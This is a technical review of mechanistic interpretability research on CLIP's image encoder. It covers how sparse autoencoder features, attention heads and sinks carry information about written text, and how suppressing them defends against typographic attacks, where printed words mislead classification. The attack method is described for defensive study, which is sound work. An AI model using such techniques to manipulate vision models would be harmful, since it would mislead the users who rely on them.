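In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries on every layer of a B/32 model. Each dictionary expands a token's 768 entries into 49,152 features. To see which features can influence the output, they set one feature at a time to a very high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 had an effect concentrated on one or a few words. About 100 of these shifted all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". A sample of a quarter of the layer's features could promote about 550 of the words, while a sample of a quarter of its neurons could promote about 50.

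To find text features, Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet-100 pictures with copies on which they had printed misleading words. They selected every feature whose average activity was higher on the copies by more than a threshold τ:

mean of fⱼ on pictures with added text > mean of fⱼ on clean pictures + τ

This selection can miss features for words or styles of lettering that were rare in the copies. The team therefore added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature. This threshold is well above the typical similarity between random directions in 768 dimensions, which is about 0.04. With τ = 1, the final set contained 495 features, or 1% of the dictionary.

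They then set these features to zero in the last layer. Only the class token is still in use at that point, so the intervention amounts to subtracting the text features from it:

x′ = x − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) nⱼ, summed over the 495 features

The projection, by comparison, discards the same directions for every image. Here the amount subtracted depends on how active the features are, and on a picture without writing most of them should be close to zero. This probably explains much of the difference in clean accuracy in the following table, in which the results for the projection come from Azuma and Matsui's tests:

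| Test set | Learned projection | Suppressed text features |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 43.3% → 77.8% | 54% → 79% |
| PAINT | 50.0% → 55.5% | 63% → 67% |
| RTA-100 | 47.2% → 57.6% | 66% → 72% |
| ImageNet, no added text | 62.0% → 54.4% | 0.7 points lower |

The unmodified models differ by 11 to 19 points on the attacked sets, so the final scores are not comparable. The improvements can be roughly compared, and the projection's are larger on all three sets. Both methods help most on Disentangling, perhaps because its short list of labels leaves CLIP few alternatives to the correct one once the written word has less influence. The four-point gain on PAINT corresponds to about four photographs.

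Joseph and colleagues described their results as state of the art. Their method beat Defense-Prefix, the learned caption token, by one point on PAINT but did worse on the other two sets. Using both together raised accuracy on Disentangling to 88%, more than either achieved alone, so each method corrects some errors that the other misses.

The team reported no controls for writing in which they suppressed random features or individual neurons. They did run these controls in a separate experiment on hair color in portraits, and neither helped as much as suppressing the chosen features. Suppression worked best for hair color in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0 to 11), but they tested the text features only in the last layer. Suppressing features in that layer is too late to undo any effect that the writing has already had on other features. Keeping the rest of the activation intact also means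 leaving the remainder ε(x) in place, and this remainder can be large. One of the team's dictionaries for the last layer reproduced only 78% of the variation in the activations.

### Text features in ordinary photographs

Text features can cause errors even without an attacker. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 30,000 features on the final class token of several CLIP models and looked for features that contribute to wrong answers on ImageNet photographs. In an L/14 model, they found features that respond to printed captions, watermarks, and the letter O or the digit 0. These features stood out because they were strongly active but matched none of the thousands of object names the team used as labels.

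A feature that responds to watermarks need not affect any particular answer. To estimate how much feature j contributes to the similarity y between an image and a caption, Dreyer and colleagues multiplied the feature's activity by the gradient of y with respect to it:

Rⱼ = fⱼ · ∂y/∂fⱼ ∝ fⱼ · [cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x)]

Here vⱼ is the feature's direction after the final normalization and linear map, t is the caption vector and x is the image vector. An older method, the logit lens, uses only the first cosine, which measures how well the feature's direction matches the caption. The second term corrects for the image vector's existing direction. If a feature points exactly along x, the two terms cancel, because the feature only makes x longer and leaves its similarity to the caption unchanged. Setting the features ranked highest by this score to zero reduced the similarity to the correct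 caption faster than zeroing features chosen with the logit lens.

They then searched a fifth of ImageNet's training images for errors in a B/16 model. For each class, they calculated how much every feature normally contributes on images of that class. On images of other classes that nonetheless scored highly, they flagged features whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. Manual review of the flagged features produced 232 cases of confusion:

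| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| misleading associations, such as typical backgrounds | 57 |
| writing in the image | 21 |

Writing therefore accounts for 9% of these cases. Each case is a feature that misleads CLIP on a group of images, and the groups can differ in size, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often CLIP makes such mistakes.

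Better captions helped CLIP separate objects from misleading writing. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a random image of the right class scores higher than a random image with the misleading writing. Using full class names and phrases such as "an image of a" raised this rate by 11.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. They suggested that a short word in the picture matches a longer caption less well. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors told such images apart better than captions did, so the vectors contain information about the object that comparing them with captions does not use. Writing can still fool such classifiers, as OpenAI's "trash" and "pizza" attacks did with one.

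Dreyer and colleagues did not switch off the text features they found, so the evidence that these features cause the errors comes from the attribution score. They named the features using another CLIP-style model, which they acknowledged may have its own biases.

### From a direction to the components behind it

Together these experiments show that simple operations can remove most of the information about writing from CLIP's output. They don't show how many components produce that information. If two heads each add one unit of a "taxi" direction to the class token, removing that direction from the final vector has the same effect as it would if twenty heads had each added a tenth of a unit. A single head may also add information about both writing and objects, in which case switching it off would remove more than removing the direction does.

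Features of a sparse dictionary have the same limitation. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the 2026 study of units inside single heads, tested one dictionary trained on all heads of a layer together. On average, the head that contributed most to a feature accounted for only 10% to 14% of it, compared with 6% to 8% by chance. Most features thus mix the output of many heads and cannot be attributed to a single one. The study's main method avoids this by using a separate encoder for each head.

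Removing a direction can also reduce reading accuracy far more than switching off the heads that seem responsible for it. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Steinberg and Gal switched off the 93 of 720 heads that attended more to writing than to the background. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 points when they switched off 93 random heads and up to 69.6 points when they removed directions. Other heads may pass on the same information, or a head's attention may not reliably show what it copies.

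Hufe and colleagues found heads in the second half of CLIP's image encoder that pass information about writing to the class token. A known text direction can help find such heads. The class token is a sum that includes a part from each head, so its dot product with that direction is the sum of the parts' dot products, and each head's contribution can be calculated separately.

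## Splitting the image vector into contributions from single heads

Captions can describe what a single head adds to the image vector, just as they can describe a neuron's direction. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used captions to label heads automatically, a year before their study of neurons. One head got five descriptions, all naming letters of the alphabet.

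### The sum

Applying the final linear map P to every term of the class token's sum gives the image vector:

x = P z₀ + Σₗ P Aₗ + Σₗ P Mₗ

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, and Aₗ and Mₗ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer l add to it. The attention term splits further, into one vector for each head h and each token i from which the head copies:

P Aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ cₗₕᵢ, where cₗₕᵢ = aₗₕᵢ · P Wₗₕ zₗᵢ

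The number aₗₕᵢ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to token i, zₗᵢ is that token's state when it enters the layer, and Wₗₕ is the head's fixed matrix. The normalization before P is nonlinear, but its mean and standard deviation are known once the model has processed an image, so the step can be divided among the terms.

As an invented example, take the photograph of a clock with a note that reads "taxi". Suppose that only three heads contribute and that the two captions point in perpendicular directions. Each head's contribution then has one number for "clock" and one for "taxi":

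| Term | Clock | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, which responds to objects | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Head B, which responds to colors | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head C, which reads the note | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.9 |

CLIP labels the image "taxi". Without head C, the scores are 0.7 for "clock" and 0.1 for "taxi", so CLIP labels it "clock". We can also split head C's contribution by patch. If 80% of its attention goes to the note, where the copied vector is (0, 1), and the rest goes to patches where the copied vector is (0, 0), then all of the 0.8 that head C adds to the "taxi" score comes from the note.

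Adding up the terms by patch instead of by head gives a map of which parts of the image support a caption. Gandelsman and colleagues used these maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet images. The maps labeled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six older methods. Patch tokens late in the network therefore still mostly describe their own part of the image.

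### Which layers write to the output

To find which terms matter, the team replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, a method called mean-ablation. In the example, if head C's average contribution is (0.1, 0.1), mean-ablating it changes the sum to (0.8, 0.2). The replacement happens only in the final sum, so every later layer still receives its original input.

The team tested three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after averaging the MLP terms, the terms that heads copy from the class token itself, or both:

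| Model | Unmodified | MLP terms | Class token's own terms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed once the averaging extended into those four. So nearly all the information that distinguishes ImageNet classes enters the class token's final sum through late heads that copy from patches. In L/14, the last four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads.

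Mean-ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is the same for every image, and this part can affect accuracy. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) set everything except the heads to zero in an OpenCLIP L-size model. Its average accuracy on ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%.

### How TextSpan describes a head

TextSpan, the team's labeling algorithm, looks for a short list of descriptions that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output. It starts with the head's contributions to many images and a large pool of candidate descriptions, whose vectors it first projects onto the space that the head's outputs occupy. It then repeats four steps:

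1. Take the dot product of every description with every output.
2. Choose the description whose dot products vary most across images.
3. Remove that description's direction from all outputs.
4. Remove it from all remaining descriptions too.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the candidates are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the outputs have variances of 4.5, 3.06 and 0.5, so TextSpan chooses the first candidate. Removing that candidate's direction reduces the second candidate to (0, 0.6) and its variance to 0.18, because most of its variance came from the direction it shared with the first. The third candidate's variance is still 0.5, so TextSpan chooses it next.

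The pool contained 3,498 descriptions. ChatGPT wrote a general set, and the team then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, including colors and letters. Many of the descriptions available for a head are about letters, partly because the researchers were already looking for letter patterns.

One check replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads in L/14 with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and replaced all other terms with their averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This is only limited evidence for the labels, because a head in this model writes to only about 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions can cover nearly all of them. Comparing different pools of descriptions is more informative. ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

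### The roles, and the letter head

Many heads in L/14 received descriptions with an obvious common theme. Layers and heads are counted from 0, so L22.H8 is a head in the second-to-last of 24 layers.

| Head | Role | Examples from its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H1 | shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| L22.H11 | color | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
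| L21.H11 | location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| L23.H10 | counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H8 | letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

The remaining descriptions of L22.H8 name the letters D, T and X. TextSpan removes each chosen direction before picking the next, so one such description would probably be enough for a head that only signaled the presence of writing. The five different letters suggest that the head's output also depends on what is written.

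Letters also appear in other lists, mixed with unrelated descriptions. L23.H11 has N and J alongside "A fin" and "Unusual angle", while L20.H5, L20.H9 and L21.H4 each have one letter. L21.H5 has "Artwork featuring typographic patterns". These descriptions refer to letters or lettering, not whole words or logos. The counting head is ambiguous, because "Image with six subjects" refers to how many things are in a picture, while "The number fifteen" may refer to a written numeral.

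Basile and colleagues showed that TextSpan is nearly identical to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an existing signal-processing method. They then described only the direction along which each head's output varies most. For L22.H8, the result closely matched TextSpan's list, so a single direction accounts for most of what the list describes. They also labeled L23.H10 a number head because it stood out on two sets of digit images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

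L22.H8 also writes to the patch tokens, and its output there was less similar to its output at the class token than for any other head in the last four layers. At the patches, the main direction matched descriptions such as "An irregular shape" and "italic text", and letters appeared only in the second direction. The label "letters" therefore fits the head's contribution to the image vector better than its output as a whole.

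### Do other CLIP models have letter heads?

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models. ChatGPT gave each head a one-word label based on the head's top five descriptions. Three other language models judged whether each description fit the label, and a description counted as fitting only if all three agreed. The share of heads whose five descriptions all fit ranged from 17% in OpenAI's B/32 to 33% in the LAION-trained L/14.

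L22.H8 in that L/14 model was the only head labeled "Letters" with a perfect score. The LAION-trained B/16 has three weaker candidates, each with three fitting descriptions: a "Letters" head and a "Numbers" head in the last layer, and a "Text" head three layers earlier. In OpenAI's B/32, a head labeled "Word" had at most one fitting description. The published lists leave out heads that scored two or four, so there could be more candidates.

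A perfect score can also mean little, because some heads earned it with labels such as "Descriptions" or "Visual", which fit almost any caption. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024), people checked the labels of the same six models by hand. They found that 14.5% of heads in one B/32 model had at least three fitting descriptions, whereas the language models' scores imply 63%. The labels may have changed between the two studies, but a gap this large makes the percentages hard to rely on.

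### Removing the heads behind a misleading cue

If heads have separate roles, removing the right ones should make CLIP ignore a misleading cue. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. CLIP often mistakes a land bird for a water bird when the background is water, and the reverse. The team read through the TextSpan lists, marked every head that described a location, and mean-ablated those heads' contributions to the image vector. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

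| Model | Unmodified | Ten random heads removed (best of five trials) | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Overall accuracy rose to about 84% in all three models, from between 73% and 77%. The labels clearly helped in L/14, although a lucky random choice of heads would have gained 10 of the 25 points. In the other two models, using the labels gained 5 to 6 points more than choosing heads at random. Accuracy fell where the background had been useful. For water birds on water, it dropped 5.6 points in B/16 and 7.5 in H/14, but only one point in L/14.

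A misleading word is a similar kind of cue, and the same method would remove the letter head. The team didn't test it on typographic attacks, but later studies intervened directly on text-reading heads.

Madasu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether heads have specific roles. When they set the attention weights of the location heads in OpenAI's B/16 to zero, accuracy at naming the country of a photograph fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Zeroing the weights also affects later layers, unlike mean-ablation of the final sum.

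### Keeping the useful heads

Basile and colleagues did the opposite and kept only a few heads. They ranked all heads of several models for each dataset, kept the top 5% (about 19 heads in the L-size OpenCLIP model) and set every other term of the sum to zero. The two digit datasets come closest to a reading test:

| Terms kept in the OpenCLIP L-size model | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| all | 54% | 41% |
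| 5% of heads, chosen at random | 25% | 24% |
| 5% of heads, chosen by accuracy on labeled images | 85% | 53% |
| all heads, each with a learned weight | 97% | 70% |

A few heads thus identify digits better than the full image vector does, because the other terms obscure their contribution. In OpenAI's B-size model, however, the selected heads scored 50% on MNIST and the full vector 52%. The heads chosen for MNIST and SVHN overlapped with those chosen for traffic signs, which suggests that some heads serve several tasks that involve symbols.

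ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, works within each head or MLP block. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a component's output varies on ImageNet, then learns a weight for each direction:

X′ = Φ⁻¹ diag(λ) Φ (X − μ)

Here X is the component's output, μ is its average, Φ changes the basis to the component's own directions, and λ contains the learned weights. On SVHN, ResiDual reached 86%. Applying the same reweighting to the directions of the finished image vector reached 64%, and an unrestricted linear map of that vector, with over ten times as many learned parameters, reached 75%. Information about digits is therefore easier to separate within the components than after CLIP has added their outputs together.

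But the 19 selected heads can't recognize digits by themselves. The team ran the whole model before discarding any terms, so these heads could use everything that earlier layers had computed.

### Models other than CLIP

Specialized heads also occur in image encoders trained without captions. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the decomposition to five other vision transformers, including DINO, which is trained on images alone. Their program works backwards from the output and splits every linear step into its parts until it reaches a nonlinear one. Since these models have no text encoder, the team learned a separate linear map from each component to CLIP's space. A penalty kept the maps close to rotations so that they would not change which features dominate a component.

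They found that one component often encodes several features and that several components share one feature. They therefore scored how closely each component's output tracks the complete vector on a given feature, such as color or location, instead of assigning each component a label. When they removed the ten components most specific to location, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose in all six models they tested. It rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in a CLIP B/16 and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. Writing was not among the eight features they used.

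More recent studies found specialization with other methods. *Head Pursuit* (2025) applied matching pursuit to LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, and reported that intervening on a small set of selected heads in LLaVA's language model significantly disrupted image classification. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that some heads of a vision transformer attend to objects and others to the background. Some heads may be harmful. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) improved CLIP's image vectors for various tasks by ablating heads that lowered performance.

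### What direct contributions leave out

Each contribution in the sum is a direct effect. Suppose a head in layer 14 copies the word "taxi" from the note to other patches, and L22.H8 later copies it from there to the class token. The word's entire contribution then appears in L22.H8's term, even though the word might not have reached the class token without the earlier head. Mean-ablating the earlier head's term in the sum would not change that contribution, because L22.H8 would still receive its original input.

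TextSpan's labels cover only layers 20 to 23 of L/14, whereas Hufe and colleagues looked at the whole second half of the encoder. A head in layer 14 could be essential for reading text and still have no label. Its direct contribution might be too small to describe, or its output might be in a form that only later layers can use and that no caption matches.

The labels have limits even for late heads. TextSpan always returns the best descriptions in its pool, so a head that responds to brand names might get a list of letters if the pool contains letters but no brands. The labels also depend on the images, since a text-reading head's output varies mainly for other reasons when few images contain writing. Gandelsman and colleagues gave three possible reasons why many heads have no clear theme: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or the role may appear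 only when several heads act together.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* calls the discovery of letter-reading heads by such methods superficial, partly because they make too little use of where in the image a head gets its information. TextSpan works with a head's total output, summed over all patches. The separate patch terms could show whether L22.H8 gets its information about letters from the patches with writing, but not whether those patches got it from somewhere else.

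## Finding the heads that attend to writing

Gandelsman and colleagues' labels describe only what late heads add to the image vector. In *Dyslexify*, first published as *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe and colleagues instead measured at which layer a written word becomes readable in the class token, then looked for heads that attend to the patches containing the word. They did this for five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

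### Probes at every layer

The team trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer, using ImageNet-100-typo, in which every picture has the name of a wrong category printed on it. One probe predicts the object and the other predicts the printed word. There are 100 categories, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The team picked the words at random, so recognizing the object barely helps predict the word.

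The object probe improves gradually with each layer. The word probe does poorly in the early layers, improves sharply in the second half of the encoder and exceeds 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. The B-size model correctly names the object in 47% of these pictures, even though the word must be readable from the class token in nearly all of them. A readable word therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

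This reading test is easy because the probe only has to distinguish 100 known names in three common fonts, and a few letters of each name might be enough. Materzyńska and colleagues' test, with 20,000 candidate words, was much harder.

The probes test only the class token, so the sharp rise shows when information about the word reaches that token, not when the encoder recognizes the word. The encoder may already have recognized it at earlier layers, in the patches where it appears. Training probes on the patch tokens could test this.

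Connecting a word with the thing it names is a further step. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compared how vision encoders represent pictures of words and photographs of objects. These representations became strongly aligned only in the deepest layers, after the encoders could recognize both objects and text. Larger models and more training data improved this alignment more than text-rich training data did. Hufe and colleagues' word probe can't distinguish between recognizing a word and connecting it with its object, because the probe succeeds whether the class token represents the word's spelling or its meaning.

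The team trained the same kind of probe on two medical CLIP models, WhyXrayCLIP for X-rays and WhyLesionCLIP for skin lesions. The word probes did better on the X-ray model, possibly because it saw more writing in training, since X-rays often contain markers such as the letter R. But the team compared only two models, which differ in other ways too.

### Attention blocks and MLP blocks

The team also measured how each layer's attention block and MLP block changed the probes' accuracy. For both objects and words, accuracy rose after attention blocks and tended to fall after MLP blocks.

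The architecture partly explains this result. An MLP block processes the class token on its own, so it can only make the information already there easier or harder to extract with a linear probe, and can't add anything new about the picture.

Hufe and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks compress or discard information. As a check, they estimated the class token's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions along which it varies. They applied principal component analysis to the activations for 5% of the training pictures and found the smallest k for which

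(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.95

Here λⱼ is the variance along the j-th direction, with directions sorted from largest variance to smallest, and d is the number of entries in the class token. In the B-size model, k mostly rose after attention blocks and fell after MLP blocks, most clearly in layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0). Near the end of the network, the MLP blocks of layers 9 and 11 instead raised k, and the attention block of layer 11 lowered it sharply. The team suggested that deeper layers may have more specialized roles.

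Intrinsic dimension can fall without any loss of information. Suppose the class token varies along ten directions with a variance of 1 each, so that k is 10. If an MLP block adds a variance of 200 along a new direction, that direction accounts for 200/210 of the total, or 95.2%, and k falls to 1, even though the original ten directions still carry the same information. The drop in probe accuracy is better evidence of a loss, but the information could remain in a form that a linear probe can't read.

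Because of these results, the team searched only the attention heads for the components behind typographic attacks. That is reasonable for the step that brings the word to the class token, but MLP blocks may still help recognize the word at the patches before any head copies it.

### The typographic attention score

To find heads that attend to writing, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from the website Unsplash that contained little writing and added text at the bottom center of each. With the text always in the same place, they knew which patches to check. A head's typographic attention score is

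T = average over images of (Σ aₜ over patches with text) / (Σ aₜ over all patches)

where aₜ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to patch t. Both sums leave out the attention that the class token gives to itself. (The published formula doesn't divide by the number of images, but the reported scores lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages.) The team adapted the idea from *Attention Tracker* (2024), in which Hung and colleagues used attention patterns to detect malicious instructions in the input of language models.

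A B/16 model has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. If the text region is the bottom two rows, it contains 28 patches, and a head that attends evenly to all patches scores 28/196 = 0.14. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the text patches, 10% to the other patches and 60% to the class token would score 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

A head that gives 0.3% of its attention to the text patches, 0.1% to the other patches and 99.6% to the class token also scores 0.75, because the score measures how a head divides its attention between text patches and other patches, not how much attention the patches get in total.

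In the first version of the paper, the heads of the B-size model scored 26.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Most heads scored close to 21.4%, which that version gives as the score for even attention, while a few reached about three times the average. Since 21.4% equals 3/14, the team apparently counted three rows as text at first and later changed this to two.

The team marked heads that scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 3 of the 144 heads would exceed this cutoff, so exceeding it means little by itself. But a score of three times the mean is about 3.7 standard deviations above it, which would be very unlikely under that distribution.

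In the B-size model, the high-scoring heads are all in the second half of the layers, and the word probe's accuracy starts to rise sharply only after the first of them. The other four models show a similar match between high-scoring layers and rising probe accuracy. This would be expected if these heads bring the word to the class token. However, the probes test whole layers, each with at least 12 heads, so they can't show which head is responsible.

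Another weakness is that the text is always in the same place. A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would score high even if it did not respond to writing. Scoring the same photographs without the added text would reveal such heads.

Some evidence suggests that position matters in small models. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, researchers added a strip of text along one edge of each picture and ranked heads by a score based partly on what each head copies. They then suppressed each head individually and measured how much this improved object accuracy on attacked images. In B/16, the rank correlation between score and improvement was 0.57 for real words and about 0.55 when the strip was blank or a solid color. In H/14, it was 0.35 for real words and at most 0.18 for strips without text. The heads that matter for attacks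 on B/16 therefore overlap with heads that respond to borders of any kind, while those in H/14 respond more specifically to writing.

### Head 5 of layer 6

The highest-scoring head in the B-size model is head 5 of layer 6, the seventh of 12 layers.

For this head, Hufe and colleagues measured the total attention that the class token gives to the patches, which the score leaves out. The total tends to be higher for ImageNet-100-typo than for similar pictures without added words. The words in that dataset appear at random positions, so the head's response can't depend only on text being at the bottom.

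The values form a single peak for pictures with added words and two peaks for unaltered pictures. The researchers looked at unaltered pictures from the higher peak and found watermarks, copyright tags and other incidental writing, so the head also responds to writing that they had not added.

The total attention to patches separates pictures with added words from unaltered ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.887. This is the probability that a random picture with an added word has a higher value than a random unaltered picture, so 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect separation. Watermarks lower the result because all unaltered pictures are counted as free of text. For example, if 23% of the unaltered pictures contained writing, a perfect detector that responded equally to that writing and to the added words would score only 0.77 + 0.23/2 = 0.885.

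A linear classifier the team trained for the same task scored a perfect 1.0. But it had learned superficial features of the printed words in this dataset and classified many unaltered pictures with real writing as having no text. The head's attention was less accurate on the test but seems to be a better sign of writing in general.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that responds to writing still has to attend to something when an image contains no writing. Transformers often use an attention sink for this, which *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines as a position that attracts a disproportionate share of attention from many tokens. Sinks typically contain little information, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). In LLaMA and other language models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

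A sink's key attracts attention regardless of content, and its value is close to zero, as *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) explains. A head that gives most of its attention to a sink therefore adds very little to the token it updates.

Hufe and colleagues suggested that head 5 uses the class token as its sink. As an invented example, suppose that the class token's query gives a score of 6 for the class token itself and 0 for each of the 196 patches. After exponentiation these become 403 and 1, so the class token gets 403/599, or 67%, of the attention. Now suppose someone adds a word that covers four patches, and each of them also scores 6:

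| Attention goes to | No text | Word on four patches |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 67% | 18% |
| Patches with text | none | 73% |
| Other patches | 33% | 9% |

The class token and the other patches have the same scores in both cases. The patches with text reduce the attention that the class token and other patches receive only because the weights have to sum to one.

This explanation fits a result from Gandelsman and colleagues. They replaced what heads copy from the class token to itself with its average across images, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. So what heads take from the class token varies little in ways that matter for recognizing objects, though it may not be close to zero.

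Still, the class token is an unusual sink. The object probes show that it collects information about the picture throughout the network, whereas a typical sink contains little. Also, a sink usually has to draw attention from many tokens, and the evidence for head 5 covers only the class token's attention to itself. The team presented the sink as one possible interpretation. If that interpretation is correct, it would explain why attention reweighting, which moves a head's attention onto the class token, can block the influence of writing with few side effects. The head is already close to that state when a picture has no text.

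Patches can become sinks too. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) followed an image through CLIP's L/14 model and found tokens with unusually large activations that became sinks in layers 11 to 13, drawing much of the attention from all tokens.

Such sinks can distort the typographic attention score. The head that gives 30% of its attention to text, 10% to other patches and 60% to the class token scores 0.75. If the 60% went to a sink patch outside the text region instead, the score would fall to 0.30, although the head's attention to the text would not change. A sink patch in the bottom rows would raise the score.

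### Why attention to text is not enough

A head can attend to a word without passing it on. The typographic attention score uses only the attention weights and ignores the values, which determine what the head copies.

For example, a head that attends strongly to a yellow sticky note might copy only the note's color. Another might indicate that the picture contains writing, but not which word is written. A patch token can also contain information that earlier heads copied from elsewhere in the picture, so a head that attends to the note could also copy information about the object next to it.

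The results for head 5 show that it responds to the presence of writing, but not whether it passes on which word is written. A word probe trained on this head's output alone would test this more directly. In the experiments with text along the edge, ranking the heads of B/16 with scrambled letters gave almost the same order as ranking them with real words (rank correlation 0.98). The score used for the ranking therefore finds heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not the letters form words.

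Attention can also make a head seem less focused on text than it is. *Label-Free Localization* illustrates this with a picture of a boar and a neon sign that reads "cauliflower". In two late heads of B/16, the attention maps included areas outside the text, while a method that also takes the values into account traced the heads' strongest features to the sign. An attention score would probably rank such heads too low. The same study measures a head's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the class token. This length depends on both attention and values, but it doesn't show what the vector represents.

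Results from vision-language models also suggest caution in judging a head's importance by its attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that in some of these models, removing a visual sink changed the attention map but left the answers nearly the same. When Steinberg and Gal switched off the heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to writing than to the background, the model lost only a small part of its reading ability.

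Hufe and colleagues use the attention score to decide the order in which to switch heads off, then measure whether attacks still work. This test can show that the selected heads matter even if the score is a poor measure of what they copy. But the search stops before it has tested every head, so a poor ranking could make it miss important ones.

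## Finding the heads by what they write

The typographic attention score measures where a head's attention goes, but not what the head copies from there. In 2026, six researchers at the University of Virginia published two methods that account for both. The first, which Liu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV, tests each head with random directions. The second, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learns a sparse dictionary for each head.

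Both methods select heads only from the last fifth of the layers. In B/16 these are layers 10 and 11, which have 24 heads in total, so neither method can select head 5 of layer 6, which ranks first by attention.

### Tracing a direction back to the patches

A head's output for the class token is the weighted average o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the share of attention that token j gets and vⱼ is that token's value. Let u be a direction in the space of these values. The strength of u in the output is

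F = o · u = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ · u)

The shares aⱼ come from a softmax over raw attention scores sⱼ. Differentiating F with respect to one of these scores gives

∂F/∂sⱼ = aⱼ · (vⱼ · u − F)

The gradient is positive if slightly more attention to token j would make u stronger in the output, which happens when the token's value contains more of u than the head's current weighted average of the values. A token that gets almost no attention has a gradient near zero, whatever its value contains.

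As an invented example, suppose that a head divides its attention between a patch showing a note (80%) and a patch showing a mug (20%). Direction A is present only in the note's value, and direction B only in the mug's:

| Patch | Attention | Strength of A | Gradient for A | Strength of B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.16 |
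| Mug | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16 | 1 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 |

The typographic attention score is 0.8 in both cases. The gradients show that the head gets direction A from the note and direction B from the mug.

Liu and colleagues turn the gradients into a text attribution score by setting negative gradients to zero and averaging the rest separately over two groups of patches:

text attribution score = M_text / (M_text + M_other)

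Here M_text is the average over patches with writing, and M_other is the average over all other patches. Both averages exclude the class token. In the example, the score is 1 for direction A and 0 for direction B. Because the formula compares averages per patch, equal averages give a score of 0.5 no matter how much of the picture the writing covers.

The team adds text to ordinary pictures so that they know where it is. The words vary in font and color and appear along a randomly chosen edge, so a head that always attends to the bottom of the picture has no advantage, although a head that responds to borders in general still might.

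### Random directions

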